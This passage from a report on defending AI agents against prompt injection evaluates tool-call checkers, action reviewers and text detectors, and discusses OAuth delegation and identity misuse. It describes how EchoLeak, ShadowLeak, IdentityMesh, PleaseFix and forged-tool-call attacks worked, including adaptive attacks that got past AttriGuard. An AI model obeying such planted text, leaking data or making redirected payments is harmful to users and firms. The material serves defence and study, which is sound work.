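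A simpler system would let the agent work from the rewritten text throughout. He et al. tested this, and the agent completed 61.8% of harmless tasks, compared with 70.6% under AttriGuard. Rewriting can remove details the agent needs for its tool-call arguments, so AttriGuard uses the rewritten text only for the check.

The main tests used 882 attacks from AgentDojo. Four sets of attack wording succeeded 16.9% of the time on average against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 15.5% against Llama 3.3 70B. AttriGuard reduced both figures to zero. He and colleagues had removed 62 other attacks, so these results do not cover attacks that needed no tool call or in which the user had told the agent to do whatever the outside text said.

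The AttriGuard paper does not report a false-alarm rate. The nearest substitute is the share of harmless tasks the agent completed, which fell from 59.8% to 54.4% on Llama but rose from 57.6% to 67.4% on Gemini. AttriGuard also tells the agent to make independent calls together, which may have raised the completion rate enough to hide some false alarms.

AttriGuard is more likely to interrupt long tasks by mistake, because every legitimate call has to pass. If it wrongly blocked 1% of calls at random, it would interrupt about 17% of tasks with 18 calls. Llama's completion rate fell by roughly 20% on AgentDojo's travel tasks, which can require 18 calls. AttriGuard also slows the agent down. During attacks, it increased the average task time from 11.5 to 32.4 seconds on Gemini and from 14.2 to 41.2 seconds on Llama.

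He et al. also tested AttriGuard with an automated attacker that knew how the defence worked and made 200 attempts at each of 61 scenarios. It succeeded at least once in four scenarios on Gemini and six on Llama. Increasing the number of attempts to 500 on Gemini produced no further successes. The same attacker defeated MELON, another defence that reruns the agent, in 82% of the Gemini scenarios, although MELON had stopped every attack in those scenarios when the attack wording was fixed.

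All the successful attacks against AttriGuard aimed to make the agent visit a certain website. The attacker had reduced its text to a hint that the site held more information. Looking something up was a plausible part of the user's task, so the agent also visited the site in the rerun. AttriGuard had correctly found that the text contained no orders, but the visit still served the attacker.

An altered bank account could go undetected in the same way. If the attacker's email gives a new account for Harlow Paper, the rewritten email will too, because the rewriting is meant to preserve facts. The rerun may then pay the same wrong account. If it pays the account in the register instead, the judge has to choose between two payments using the bookkeeper's sentence, which mentions neither. He et al. acknowledge that their method can't verify whether content is genuine when the user has asked the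 agent to rely on it.

### How AgentVisor differs

AgentVisor, by Ying and colleagues, checks that the system instruction permits each tool call, that the call's purpose fits the user's request, and that its arguments agree with the request or with earlier steps. The checking model receives a short structured summary of earlier calls and their results, never raw outside content. If the summary kept Harlow Paper's account from the real register search, the check could catch the altered payment. PlanGuard's planner runs before any search, so it has no such record.

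When a call fails its check, AgentVisor explains the problem and gives the agent one more try. Agents under indirect attack completed 66.7% of users' tasks with this retry and 13.3% without it. But the harness runs the revised call without checking it again, so if the agent repeated the same mistake, the call would go through.

| | PlanGuard | AttriGuard | AgentVisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | InjecAgent, 1,054 attacks | AgentDojo, 882 attacks, four wordings | AgentDojo, 629 attacks, strongest wording |
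| Agent's model | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash; Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o |
| Attack success without the detector | 72.8% | 16.9%; 15.5% | 45.1% |
| Attack success with it | 0% | 0%; 0% | 0.7% |
| Effect on harmless work | 1.49% false alarms | Tasks completed: 57.6% to 67.4%; 59.8% to 54.4% | Tasks completed: 85.0% before and after |
| Added cost | Extra model runs, not timed | About three times the duration, under attack | 1.4 times the duration, or 1.7 under attack |

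The table can't be used to rank the three, because the models, attacks and instructions all differ. It does show that checking calls can stop most attacks that depend on an unexpected action. There is less evidence about altered arguments. In one of Ying and colleagues' tests, 8.9% of indirect attacks succeeded when the argument check was left out, so the other two checks do not cover altered arguments. Forged data is even harder to detect, since most of Choi and colleagues' data injections got past a model that checked the agent's actions.

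### Reviewing actions in longer attacks

In some attacks, several harmless-looking steps separate the planted text from the damage. *Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied such attacks, including one in which an agent reconciling a shop's refunds read a false note claiming that an earlier refund had never arrived. The agent checked the order, amount and payee against genuine records, then issued another refund of $3,612.59, three significant steps after reading the note. The rest of its report was complete.

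Liu and colleagues tested reviewers, models that read the record so far and decide whether the next action may go ahead. The reviewers checked only actions with consequences, such as changing a file, contacting someone or delivering a result. The study collected 479 successful attacks on the coding agents Claude Code and Codex and paired each with a harmless run of the same task. Together, these runs contained 3,112 actions to review, of which 1,140 advanced an attack.

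| Reviewer | Model used | Attack actions blocked: Claude Code; Codex | Other actions blocked: Claude Code; Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAA | Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.1%; 86.0% | 6.0%; 7.7% |
| PAA | GPT-5.5 | 88.9%; 67.9% | 21.9%; 14.0% |
| ARGUS | Claude Sonnet 5 | 44.1%; 47.3% | 32.5%; 15.8% |
| ARGUS | GPT-5.5 | 52.6%; 55.0% | 43.3%; 30.6% |
| VIGIL | Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.4%; 30.7% | 14.1%; 22.6% |
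| VIGIL | GPT-5.5 | 19.6%; 15.1% | 14.4%; 11.8% |

PAA comes from the same study that compares the reviewers, and the main comparison favors it. ARGUS and VIGIL do not review final messages, so the study counted every final message as one they had allowed. On tool calls alone, with Claude Sonnet 5, ARGUS blocked 75% of attack actions on Claude Code and 78% on Codex. PAA blocked 87% and 88%, with far fewer false blocks. With GPT-5.5 on Codex, ARGUS blocked more attack actions than PAA (90% versus 77%), but it also wrongly blocked 39% of non-attack actions, compared with PAA's 15%.

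Malicious tool calls are hard to detect because almost everything an agent does draws on sources an attacker could have written to. Liu and colleagues calculated that if a reviewer blocked every action that drew on such a source, it would stop between 84% and 100% of the actions that did not advance an attack. A payment that depends on an email, for example, is not suspicious for that reason alone.

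PAA's error rate is low but would still be noticeable in an office. With Claude Sonnet 5, it interrupted 5–7% of the harmless runs that could have been interrupted midway, and withheld the finished result in 8–14% of harmless runs. In attacks on code review, it caught only 33–78% of the attack actions, depending on the agent and the model. Often the damaging claim was already in a report, and PAA did not connect it with the final message that delivered the report.

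These results come from recorded runs, so nobody knows what the agent would have done after PAA stopped it. In 88–89% of the attacked runs, PAA with Claude Sonnet 5 would have first stopped the agent at an action that advanced the attack. The attacks were not designed to deceive the reviewers, which read the attacker's text as part of the record. Liu and colleagues expect that an instruction disguised as a fact would get past PAA if nothing else in the record contradicted it.

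### EchoLeak, where the data left in an answer

An attack can also succeed without any suspicious tool call. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's email and files. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, called the technique an "LLM Scope Violation", meaning that outside text causes the model to disclose internal data.

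*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs an attack that began with an outsider's email to an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot retrieved that email along with internal material. Its answer included an image whose web address contained confidential data. The employee's software fetched the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker's server through a Microsoft Teams service. The employee did not have to click anything and might have noticed only a broken image.

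It is unclear whether Copilot's records contained a tool call. Copilot must have searched for the email and the internal material, and that search may appear in a log as a call. But the employee's question gave Copilot a good reason to search, so the call would probably have looked normal by all three reference points. Copilot could not send email itself. According to Reddy and Gujral, the data left when the employee's software displayed the answer, without another tool call from the model.

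PlanGuard and AttriGuard would therefore have missed the leak. Gong and Deng limit PlanGuard to unauthorised tool calls, and AttriGuard delivers an answer unchecked when the agent proposes no call. Liu and colleagues treat delivering an answer as an action to review, so a reviewer like theirs would at least have received the image's address before the employee's software did.

Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it on 11 June. It rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft said it knew of no attacks on customers that used the flaw. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit, which is accurate in that it worked on a released product.

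*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier, similar flaw in the same product that left different traces. Microsoft fixed it in July 2024. A phishing email caused Copilot to automatically call tools to search the user's inbox, then put what it found in a link for the user to click. A complete log would have included those searches, which might have looked odd beside the user's request.

In ShadowLeak, an email caused ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to look for sensitive messages in a connected Gmail account and visit a web address containing the data. Because the agent made this visit, OpenAI's own systems may have recorded it. But the request came from OpenAI's servers, and *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that it could be absent from the records of the user's browser and company computers. A firm that monitored only its own equipment might have had nothing to examine. OpenAI had fixed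 the flaw by early August 2025, and the flaw is not evidence of attacks on the public.

### Forged calls that no model issued

A tool can also receive a call that the model never made. In August 2026, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi presented flaws that allow this in agent software from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and Vercel. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the software accepted data in the form of a tool call without checking that it came from the model. In several of the attacks, the model did not run, so its training and instructions could not prevent them.

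The attackers needed different kinds of access. In AWS's managed agent service, a logged-in remote user could submit a message containing a ready-made tool call, and the harness would run it. AWS now rejects such messages, and customers did not need to act. In early August, a similar attack path remained in Strands, AWS's open-source agent software. AWS warns Strands developers not to let outsiders shape the message history. An application that follows this advice is not exposed merely because it uses Strands.

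Google's software lets a developer require human approval for sensitive tools. Someone who could insert events into an agent's session history could forge that approval and run an unauthorised tool. A separate flaw let a function call in a user's message run directly. Google fixed both flaws in July. Flaws in Vercel's software let untrusted code already running inside the agent's sandbox use tools outside it, including some that retrieve secrets or deploy software. Vercel also released its fixes in July.

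The damage in each case depended on which tools the agent had. The vendors do not say in their notices whether anyone exploited the flaws before the fixes.

An attacker who forges a tool request doesn't need the model to read or obey anything, so this isn't prompt injection. The harness runs the forged request like any other, so a useful definition of tool-call anomaly has to include it, even if a tool call strictly means a request from the model.

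A detector that inspects the model's output would never receive the forged call, but one placed directly in front of the tool could still compare the call with the user's task or a policy. In the AWS case, the attacker was the user, so there might be no innocent task to compare the call with, and only a policy could show that it was improper.

The one clear abnormality in the forged call is that it matches no call in the model's output. Vercel's corrected software therefore runs a request only if the model has just issued a call with the same tool name and input, and it accepts each match only once. Google now compares an approval with the tool and arguments in the original call. Ordinary software can do these checks exactly because they don't require judging anyone's intentions.

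They would stop a forged pay_invoice request at the invoice firm, but not the £1,240 payment that an attacker's email had redirected, because the model itself issued that call.

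## Identity misuse, when a hijacked agent acts with valid credentials

The bank also has no obvious reason to refuse the redirected payment, because the assistant's login is valid and permits payments to suppliers. This is identity misuse, the use of valid credentials for a purpose that the people who granted them did not authorise. The problem is older than language models, and the best-known account of it concerns a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run.

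### Hardy's compiler

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also saved statistics on how people used the programming language in a file called STAT in its own directory, SYSX, so Tymshare had given it permission to write files there.

The company kept its billing records in the same directory, in a file called BILL. A user who learned this name gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX. The user did not have permission to open the file directly.

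Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds problems with each. The compiler couldn't refuse to write in other people's directories, because users sometimes had good reason to send output there. It couldn't refuse to write to every file in SYSX, because someone with legitimate access might want output there. Blocking writes to BILL alone would leave other sensitive files exposed. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became unsafe only when Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission.

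According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler drew authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own permission over SYSX, and could not specify which one to use. Tymshare added a command for switching between them, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority.

He preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and give permission to use it. Instead of typing a file name, the user would hand the compiler a capability for the output file, so the permission would come with the request. A user with no right to change BILL would have no such capability to hand over. More generally, according to GNU's short reference page *confused deputy*, the problem can arise when designation (naming a thing) and authorisation (having permission to use it) are separate.

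### The invoice assistant as a deputy

The invoice assistant also separates naming an account from having permission to pay it. The pay_invoice tool takes a bank account as text, so anyone whose text the model reads can name one. The permission to pay comes from the login that the harness has stored. If the tool instead required a reference that only the supplier register could issue, an email could not supply a valid reference to the attacker's account.

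Hardy's remedy would help less here than it did at Tymshare. The compiler's code was fixed, so a programmer could specify one capability for the statistics and another for the debugging output. The assistant's model chooses which capability to use at every call, based on a prompt that may include the attacker's email. If the assistant held capabilities to pay both Harlow Paper and Brightwell Cleaning, the email might still lead it to use the wrong one, though the attacker could no longer add a payee.

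The attacker's position also differs, because Hardy's user ran the compiler, while someone who sends an indirect injection supplies only text. ClaudeBleed, a flaw disclosed in May 2026, is closer to the compiler case. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, it let a Chrome extension that had declared no permissions send commands to Claude, which carried them out with the user's access.

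### Stolen credentials, impersonation and excessive permissions

Three other problems can cause the same loss as identity misuse but need different remedies. OWASP's entry on identity and privilege abuse overlaps with all three.

With **stolen credentials**, the attacker has the secret itself, such as a signing key or an access token, which is data that software presents to a service to show its access rights. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) recounts a case cited by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in which foreign attackers used a stolen signing key to forge access tokens and took more than 60,000 emails from one government agency. Some systems tie each token to a cryptographic key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. This doesn't stop a hijacked assistant from misusing the token, because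 the assistant is its proper holder and has the key.

**Impersonation** means acting under someone else's identity, as when a stranger phones the bank claiming to be the bookkeeper. In identity management, the word also covers software that acts as a user with the user's consent. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agent identity, warns that people often give agents their own passwords, which can make it hard for a service to tell the agent from the person. Identity misuse doesn't require a false identity, since an assistant can log in under its own name and still pay the attacker. A forged sender name on an email is a separate problem, because it deceives the agent about who is writing.

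An agent has **excessive permissions** if it can do more than its job requires. If the invoice assistant's login could also add users to the firm's bank account, that permission would be excessive even if nobody ever attacked the assistant. Its permission to pay suppliers is not excessive, because paying them is its job, but the attacker needs no other permission to make the £1,240 payment.

### Three arrangements and the log entries they leave

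An audit log is a service's record of who did what. Its contents after an attack depend on how the firm has connected the assistant to the bank. The table shows the entry the bank's payment service might keep for the fraudulent payment under three of these arrangements. The bank does not have the firm's supplier register.

| Field | Shared service account | Bookkeeper's own session | Delegated credential |
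|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 9 October 2026, 10:42:07 | 9 October 2026, 10:42:07 | 9 October 2026, 10:42:07 |
| User | accounts-service | bookkeeper | bookkeeper |
| Actor | – | – | invoice-assistant |
| Application | accounts-integration | web-banking | office-agent |
| Permission | All payment functions | Everything the bookkeeper can do | Create payments up to £5,000 |
| Action | Pay £1,240.00, reference HP-2107, to account ending 7306 | Pay £1,240.00, reference HP-2107, to account ending 7306 | Pay £1,240.00, reference HP-2107, to account ending 7306 |
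| Result | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The user, actor and application rows follow a distinction in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness's April 2026 proposal for a technical standard. The proposal distinguishes the person who authorises an action, the party that uses this authority, and the application registered with the service. One registered application may run several agents, so its name alone may not identify the one that acted.

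A **shared service account** is a software login that several programs may use. An investigator could infer from the first entry that something with the login had made the payment, but not whether it was the assistant, a payroll program or an employee who had copied the password, or who had requested the payment. Many such accounts use an API key, a fixed string that software sends with each request, and NIST points out that a key doesn't prove the sender's identity. The firm could block further payments by disabling the login, but that would also stop every other program that relies on it.

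If the assistant made a payment in the **bookkeeper's own session**, the bank would record it as the bookkeeper's, and an investigator would reasonably suspect them first. The network address might not help tell the two apart, because an agent in the bookkeeper's browser uses the same connection. This weakens non-repudiation, the ability to show that someone took an action so that they can't credibly deny it. An honest bookkeeper couldn't use the bank's record to prove that the assistant made the payment, and a dishonest one could blame the assistant for their own theft.

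A **delegated credential** names both the user and the agent. The investigator could infer that the assistant had made this payment on the bookkeeper's authority, and could search for every other payment it had made. The firm could suspend the assistant while the bookkeeper kept working. This credential leaves the best of the three records, but only if the firm gives each agent its own identity. If four agents all log in as invoice-assistant, the entry is no more specific than one for a shared account.

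Even the delegated entry doesn't record where the account number came from. The bookkeeper might have typed it, the assistant might have misread the register, or the attacker's email might have supplied it, either in an instruction or as false information. To find out, the investigator would need the harness's log and a way to match the bank's entry to a particular tool call, such as a request identifier recorded in both places. The bank's record is still useful as a check, because an intruder's changes to the harness's log would not affect it.

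### Token exchange, step by step

Delegated credentials usually depend on OAuth, a standard that lets a person give an application limited access to a service without handing over a password. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a published internet standard also known as RFC 8693, define how software can trade one token for another. For the invoice assistant, the exchange could work as follows:

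1. The bookkeeper logs in, and the harness receives a token that represents the bookkeeper. The standard calls this the subject token.
2. The harness sends the subject token to the firm's authorisation server, the system that issues tokens. It adds an actor token that represents the assistant, and specifies which service it wants to use and what it wants to do there.
3. The server checks both tokens and applies the firm's policy. The bookkeeper's token may include a field called "may_act", which names a party that has permission to act for the bookkeeper.
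4. The server issues a new token with the bookkeeper as its subject and the assistant in a field called "act", short for actor. The token also specifies its audience (the service that should accept it), its scope (the actions it permits) and its expiry time.
5. The harness sends the new token with the payment request. The payment service checks it and can record both names.

The actor token is optional. Without one, the server can issue only an impersonation token, so the payment service can't tell the assistant from the bookkeeper. Even with one, the server doesn't have to put both names in the new token. A firm can therefore use token exchange and still have logs in which its agents never appear.

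If the harness requests the payment token just after the model has read the attacker's text, the server receives the same two valid tokens as in any other week and issues it as usual, because none of these five steps involves the supplier's email.

### Scopes and short lifetimes

Jones and colleagues recommend limiting the scope and lifetime of delegated rights because they can be abused. If software requests one token with several scopes at several services, the token covers every combination of scope and service. For example, a token for reading and writing at both the mail server and the payment service carries four rights. The assistant might need only to read mail and make payments, but the token would also let it send mail.

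Scopes are also coarse. Permission to create payments allows payments to the attacker's account as well as to Harlow Paper's. NIST mentions an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which allows more detailed permissions, such as a token that covers only one payment of £1,240 to one account. The payment service would then refuse the attacker's account if ordinary code had copied the account number into the token from the supplier register, but the token would still authorise the fraud if the harness had copied the number from the model's tool call.

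Short lifetimes mainly limit what a thief can do with a leaked token. Tokens in the standard's examples last a minute or an hour. Either would be long enough for the attack, because the assistant makes its payment within seconds of receiving the token. The harness can also request another token when the first expires.

Renewing tokens frequently gives the firm more chances to apply a changed policy. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires* describes a US National Security Agency warning that attackers can exploit outdated permissions in systems that check permissions only at startup. Cancelling a token early is harder than it sounds, because a token exchange does not closely link the new token to the old one. If the assistant receives a one-hour token at 10:40 and the firm cancels the bookkeeper's original token at 10:45, the assistant's token may keep working until 11:40 unless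 the firm has built a way to cancel it too.

### When one agent delegates to another

If the office assistant hands its payments to a separate payments agent, that agent can exchange the assistant's token for one of its own. The new token has the bookkeeper as its subject and the payments agent as its current actor, with the office assistant nested inside as an earlier actor. Each further exchange can add another layer, so the token can hold a history of the delegation.

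The service that receives the token must not use this history to decide on access. Jones and colleagues call earlier actors "informational only" and require the decision to rest on the token's main fields and the current actor. If an attacker has hijacked the office assistant but not the payments agent, then under the standard the payment service can log the office assistant's name but can't refuse the payment because of it. To stop such a payment, a firm would have to act earlier, when the payments agent asks the authorisation server for its token.

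The history may also be incomplete. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, note that the standard has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing or validating the chain over successive exchanges. They propose six sets of rules, some disclosing the full chain and others only part of it. McGuinness also finds that different kinds of token have no consistent way to represent a delegated actor. Both documents are drafts. In the meantime, a server in the middle of a chain could drop the office assistant's name, and an investigator at the bank might not be able to tell.

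Even a complete chain would omit the attacker, who never logged in to anything. In the calendar attack by Nassi and colleagues, a perfect record would list the user, the orchestrator and the phone agent, but not whoever sent the invitation.

The wording of the task can also disappear. The bookkeeper asked the office assistant to pay this week's approved invoices, but the payments agent might receive only an amount and an account number, so it could not compare the payment with the original request. NIST mentions the proposed Transaction Tokens, which would carry information about the authorisation along the whole chain to help ensure that rights shrink at each step. Whether this would help depends on how much of the bookkeeper's request the firm could express as a permission.

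### The Model Context Protocol and passed tokens

Passing a token from one program to another can also create a confused deputy. Suppose the firm's mail tool runs on an outside server, and the assistant sends that server a token. If the bank would accept the same token, a dishonest operator could use it to make payments, and a carelessly built server could be tricked into making them for someone else.

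Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) note in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* that MCP mainly uses OAuth to authorise agents. According to an essay about Hardy published by TinyFish, the June 2025 version of MCP's authorisation rules uses tokens bound to an audience and resource indicators, which let software specify the service it wants a token for. A bank that received a token meant for the mail server would find the wrong audience in it and should refuse it. A server that needs to call another service can use token exchange to get a separate token for that service.

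Users can also give away their passwords in conversation. MCP has a feature called elicitation, through which the user can be asked for more information during a task. NIST warns that this feature might be used to ask for the user's credentials, and notes that MCP's own guidance advises against using it for sensitive information.

These rules control where tokens are sent, but they don't stop injected text from reaching the agent through its prompt. The invoice assistant uses its mail token to read the attacker's email and its payment token to pay the attacker. The attack succeeds even though each token goes only to the service it was meant for.

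### IdentityMesh

*IdentityMesh* (Lanyado, Dror and Oxenberg, 30 July 2025) describes a demonstration by the security company Lasso in which an agent carried an instruction from one service to another. The demonstration used Comet, a Perplexity browser with an agent that can act on any website where the user is logged in.

The attacker filed an issue, or problem report, on GitHub that looked like troubleshooting steps. When a developer reviewed the issue in Comet, the agent treated the steps as part of its task. It opened Gmail in the developer's logged-in session and read the most recent email. It then returned to GitHub, posted the email's contents as a public comment and marked the issue as resolved.

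Nobody stole a password or a token. Browsers normally prevent a page on one site from reading a user's data on another, but Comet's agent visited both sites much as a person would, so this barrier didn't apply. The developer had the right to read the email and comment on the issue, but hadn't authorised the agent to move the email's contents to the issue.

Each service would probably have had little evidence of the hijacking. Gmail's log would probably contain a message opened in the developer's session, and GitHub's would contain a comment from the developer's account. An investigator with only the GitHub log might conclude that the developer had pasted a private email into a public page by mistake. Marking the issue as resolved could also delay discovery if colleagues look only at open issues.

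In another scenario, an outsider fills in a company's contact form, which creates a support ticket. A support worker asks an assistant to process the latest tickets. The assistant follows instructions in the ticket, collecting internal documents from Notion and conversations from Slack, then publishing them in a new GitHub issue. It uses the support worker's own access to each system.

Lanyado and colleagues argue that an agent with several logins merges identities that designers meant to keep separate. The conditions for this flaw are close to Willison's lethal trifecta, but their account also explains why checks at each service fail. MCP can give every service its own login, but it has nothing to stop an agent from carrying information between services.

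The evidence is a demonstration by Lasso, a company that sells protection against such attacks. Lasso named no victims and gave no success rate. Security Boulevard (2025) reported that the flaw also affected AI features in Opera, Microsoft Edge and Chrome, but Lasso's published browser scenario covers only Comet.

Research presented at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026 provides stronger evidence that the problem is general. The researchers demonstrated a class of attacks called PleaseFix on five browsers with agents. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, in one case a user asked Claude in Chrome to summarise an inbox, and the attacker obtained Gmail data, gained access to the user's Google Drive and took over the user's Slack, X and Claude accounts.

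PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval* lists intercepted account resets among the results. If a hijacked agent forwards a password reset message to the attacker, the attacker can choose a new password and no longer needs the agent. The identity misuse has then become credential theft, and logging the agent out won't remove the attacker.

In the GitHub attack, Comet's agent could not have opened Gmail if it had held a delegated token only for GitHub while it worked on the issue. Lanyado and colleagues recommend giving each agent one narrow identity and requiring approval before information moves between systems. They concede that a single narrow identity doesn't always help, citing a support worker as an example, presumably because answering tickets can require several systems.

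### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST began a project on these problems in February 2026 with a concept paper by Booth and colleagues. NIST proposed adapting existing standards, including OAuth, so that services could distinguish agents from people, link an agent to the user it acts for, and record the agent's actions under its own identity. It planned to start with agents inside companies and leave aside external agents from untrusted sources.

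The paper also proposed tracking the origin of user prompts and input data, so that a system could use it when deciding what an agent may do. Of the areas the paper lists, this is the most relevant to the invoice firm, because a payment service could then treat an account number from a stranger's email differently from one in the supplier register.

Existing systems may not be ready for such demands. In response to a separate NIST request for information about securing AI agents, the OpenID Foundation (2026), a standards body, wrote that agents need fine-grained results from identity infrastructure that "is still maturing".

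On 27 October, NIST followed its concept paper with ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. The principles and NIST's next planned demonstrations cover both consumers' agents and those inside companies. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. It should not be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet every principle.

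In its principles, NIST treats the confused deputy as a problem that no single control can solve. It recommends combining delegation, least privilege (giving an agent only the access it needs), an access policy kept separate from the agent, and access decisions that follow fixed rules. This is sensible advice for IdentityMesh, where the agent had access that its task didn't require. How the four controls would help is less clear when the task requires the same access the attacker wants.

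### When only the purpose is wrong

Suppose the bookkeeper is in a dispute with Brightwell Cleaning over missed visits. The firm approved invoice BC-381 for £460 before the dispute began, and the bookkeeper has decided to withhold payment. The bookkeeper asks the assistant only to list the week's approved invoices. An email from Brightwell contains an instruction to pay at once, and the assistant sends £460 to the account listed for Brightwell in the supplier register.

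The user and agent are genuine, and the assistant has permission to pay this supplier. The invoice, amount and account are all correct. In an ordinary week the bank would record the same payment in the same way. An access rule that uses only this information can be written as

decision = f(user, agent, permission, call)

If all four inputs are the same in the ordinary week and the hijacked one, the bank must either allow both payments or refuse both. Better passwords, shorter credential lifetimes and a complete chain of actors would not change this, because none of them adds an input that differs between the two weeks.

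The payment is still identity misuse if the firm gave the assistant access to make payments the bookkeeper requests. If the firm had instead told the assistant to pay every approved invoice as soon as the supplier asked, Brightwell's email would have been a legitimate trigger. Whether the payment is misuse therefore depends on the terms on which the firm granted access, and a scope that permits payments doesn't record those terms.

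One solution is to limit the assistant's permissions to what the request requires. If the harness gives the assistant a read-only token whenever the bookkeeper asks for a list, the payment to Brightwell will fail, so identity controls can stop the hijack without detecting it. But something has to work out which permissions the request needs before the assistant reads any email, and those permissions can only be as narrow as the request. If the bookkeeper had asked the assistant to pay everything on the list except disputed invoices, the assistant would have needed a payment token, and Brightwell's email could have claimed that the dispute was over.

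The bank or harness could also ask the bookkeeper to approve the payment. This would probably work here, because the bookkeeper knows about the dispute and would recognise Brightwell's name. But NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start to approve them without thinking, and compares this with attacks in which criminals send repeated login prompts until a tired user accepts one.

Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that iProov, which sells identity checks, is particularly concerned about agents that can show a valid login when nobody has verified their specific intent. Booth and colleagues asked in NIST's concept paper how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. A statement from the agent would be weak evidence in this case, because the model that followed the instructions in Brightwell's email would also write the statement,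 and it might accurately report that it was paying an approved invoice.

Identity records also can't show whether an assistant was hijacked or its user was dishonest. If the bookkeeper had secretly agreed to pay Brightwell against the firm's wishes, the delegated log entry would list the same user, agent and permission. An investigator would have to compare the bookkeeper's request with the email in the harness's log to find out whether prompt injection caused the misuse of the firm's credentials.

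## Whether the tool-call and identity stages are the hardest to see

Tool calls and logins usually leave some record, yet several security writers argue that defenders are most likely to miss a prompt injection at these stages. Security Boulevard's *The Attack Chain Your AI System is Already Missing*, for example, argues that defenders watch the prompt while the most important signs appear in the agent's later actions. Stated in full, the argument has four premises:

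1. Most monitoring inspects incoming text or traffic at the edge of the network.
2. A hijacked tool call is valid in form.
3. The credentials behind the call are valid.
4. Logs seldom link a call to the text that caused it.

The conclusion is that nobody notices the attack once the agent starts to act.

An attack can go unnoticed because an action is **unrecorded** (no log contains it), **unlinked** (a log contains it, but nothing connects it to its cause) or **ambiguous** (the log contains both the action and its cause, but a reader still can't tell whether the action was legitimate). Keeping more logs helps with unrecorded actions and adding identifiers helps with unlinked ones, but neither shows whether an ambiguous action was legitimate.

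### ARMO's eight stages

*How to Detect Prompt Injection in Production AI Agent Workloads* (Rozen, 2026) divides an attack into eight stages and lists what four kinds of security tool can detect at each. Web firewalls inspect incoming requests, code scanners look for flaws in software, cloud posture tools check settings and permissions, and runtime tools watch what programs do as they run. Rozen is chief executive of ARMO, which sells runtime tools.

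| Stage | Web firewall | Code scanner | Cloud posture tool | Runtime tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Attacker plants text in a data source | Blind | Blind | Blind | Limited |
| 2. Agent retrieves the text | Normal traffic | Blind | Blind | Departure from baseline |
| 3. Intent hijack | No context | Blind | Blind | Unusual tool call |
| 4. Reconnaissance | Blind | Blind | Settings only | Unusual system call |
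| 5. Privilege escalation | Blind | Blind | Permission settings | Unusual use of identity |
| 6. Lateral movement | Blind | Blind | Network settings | Unusual connection |
| 7. Credential access | Blind | Partial | Settings for secrets | File or environment access |
| 8. Data exfiltration | Partial | Blind | Blind | Links the whole chain |

Rozen gives no measurements for these entries, and the only column without a "blind" is the one for ARMO's own kind of product. Even if the entries are accurate, they do not show that tool calls are harder to see than the planted text, because the three older kinds of tool also miss the first two stages and the runtime tool is weakest at stage 1. The table also leaves out the two most relevant sources of evidence, the harness's own log and classifiers that read the agent's input.

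The eight stages describe an agent on a company's servers that can run commands and request new permissions. Few known attacks go that far, and none of the 36 cases that Brodt and colleagues collected got past five of their seven stages. The invoice fraud would skip Rozen's stages 4 to 7. The assistant starts no new program, gains no new permission and connects to a bank it contacts every week, so a runtime tool that monitored only the operating system and network would record nothing unusual.

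### What monitoring inspects

Neither Rozen nor Security Boulevard surveys what companies monitor, so the first premise is plausible but unmeasured. The premise also doesn't match what developers recommend. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body, describes classifiers that check a model's inputs, outputs and activations. It calls the harness a natural place for monitoring and logging because the agent's actions pass through it.

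A defender who inspects the incoming text may not see the attack there either. Zhuowen Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen text detectors on the tool outputs that an agent would read. Liu replayed the correct tool calls from AgentDojo and τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, without running a model. This produced outputs that were certainly harmless, and Liu then added attacks to them.

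Detection rates varied widely. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless text, the detector PIGuard caught 95.1% of injections in BIPIA, an older benchmark that resembles its training data, but only 2.1% in AgentDojo. The best detector, from Horizon-Labs, caught 82.2% in AgentDojo and all the injections in τ-bench. At their default settings, some detectors would also have made the agent nearly useless. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of harmless AgentDojo outputs, enough to interrupt 69.1% of the tasks. PIGuard gave its maximum score to a message confirming a password change.

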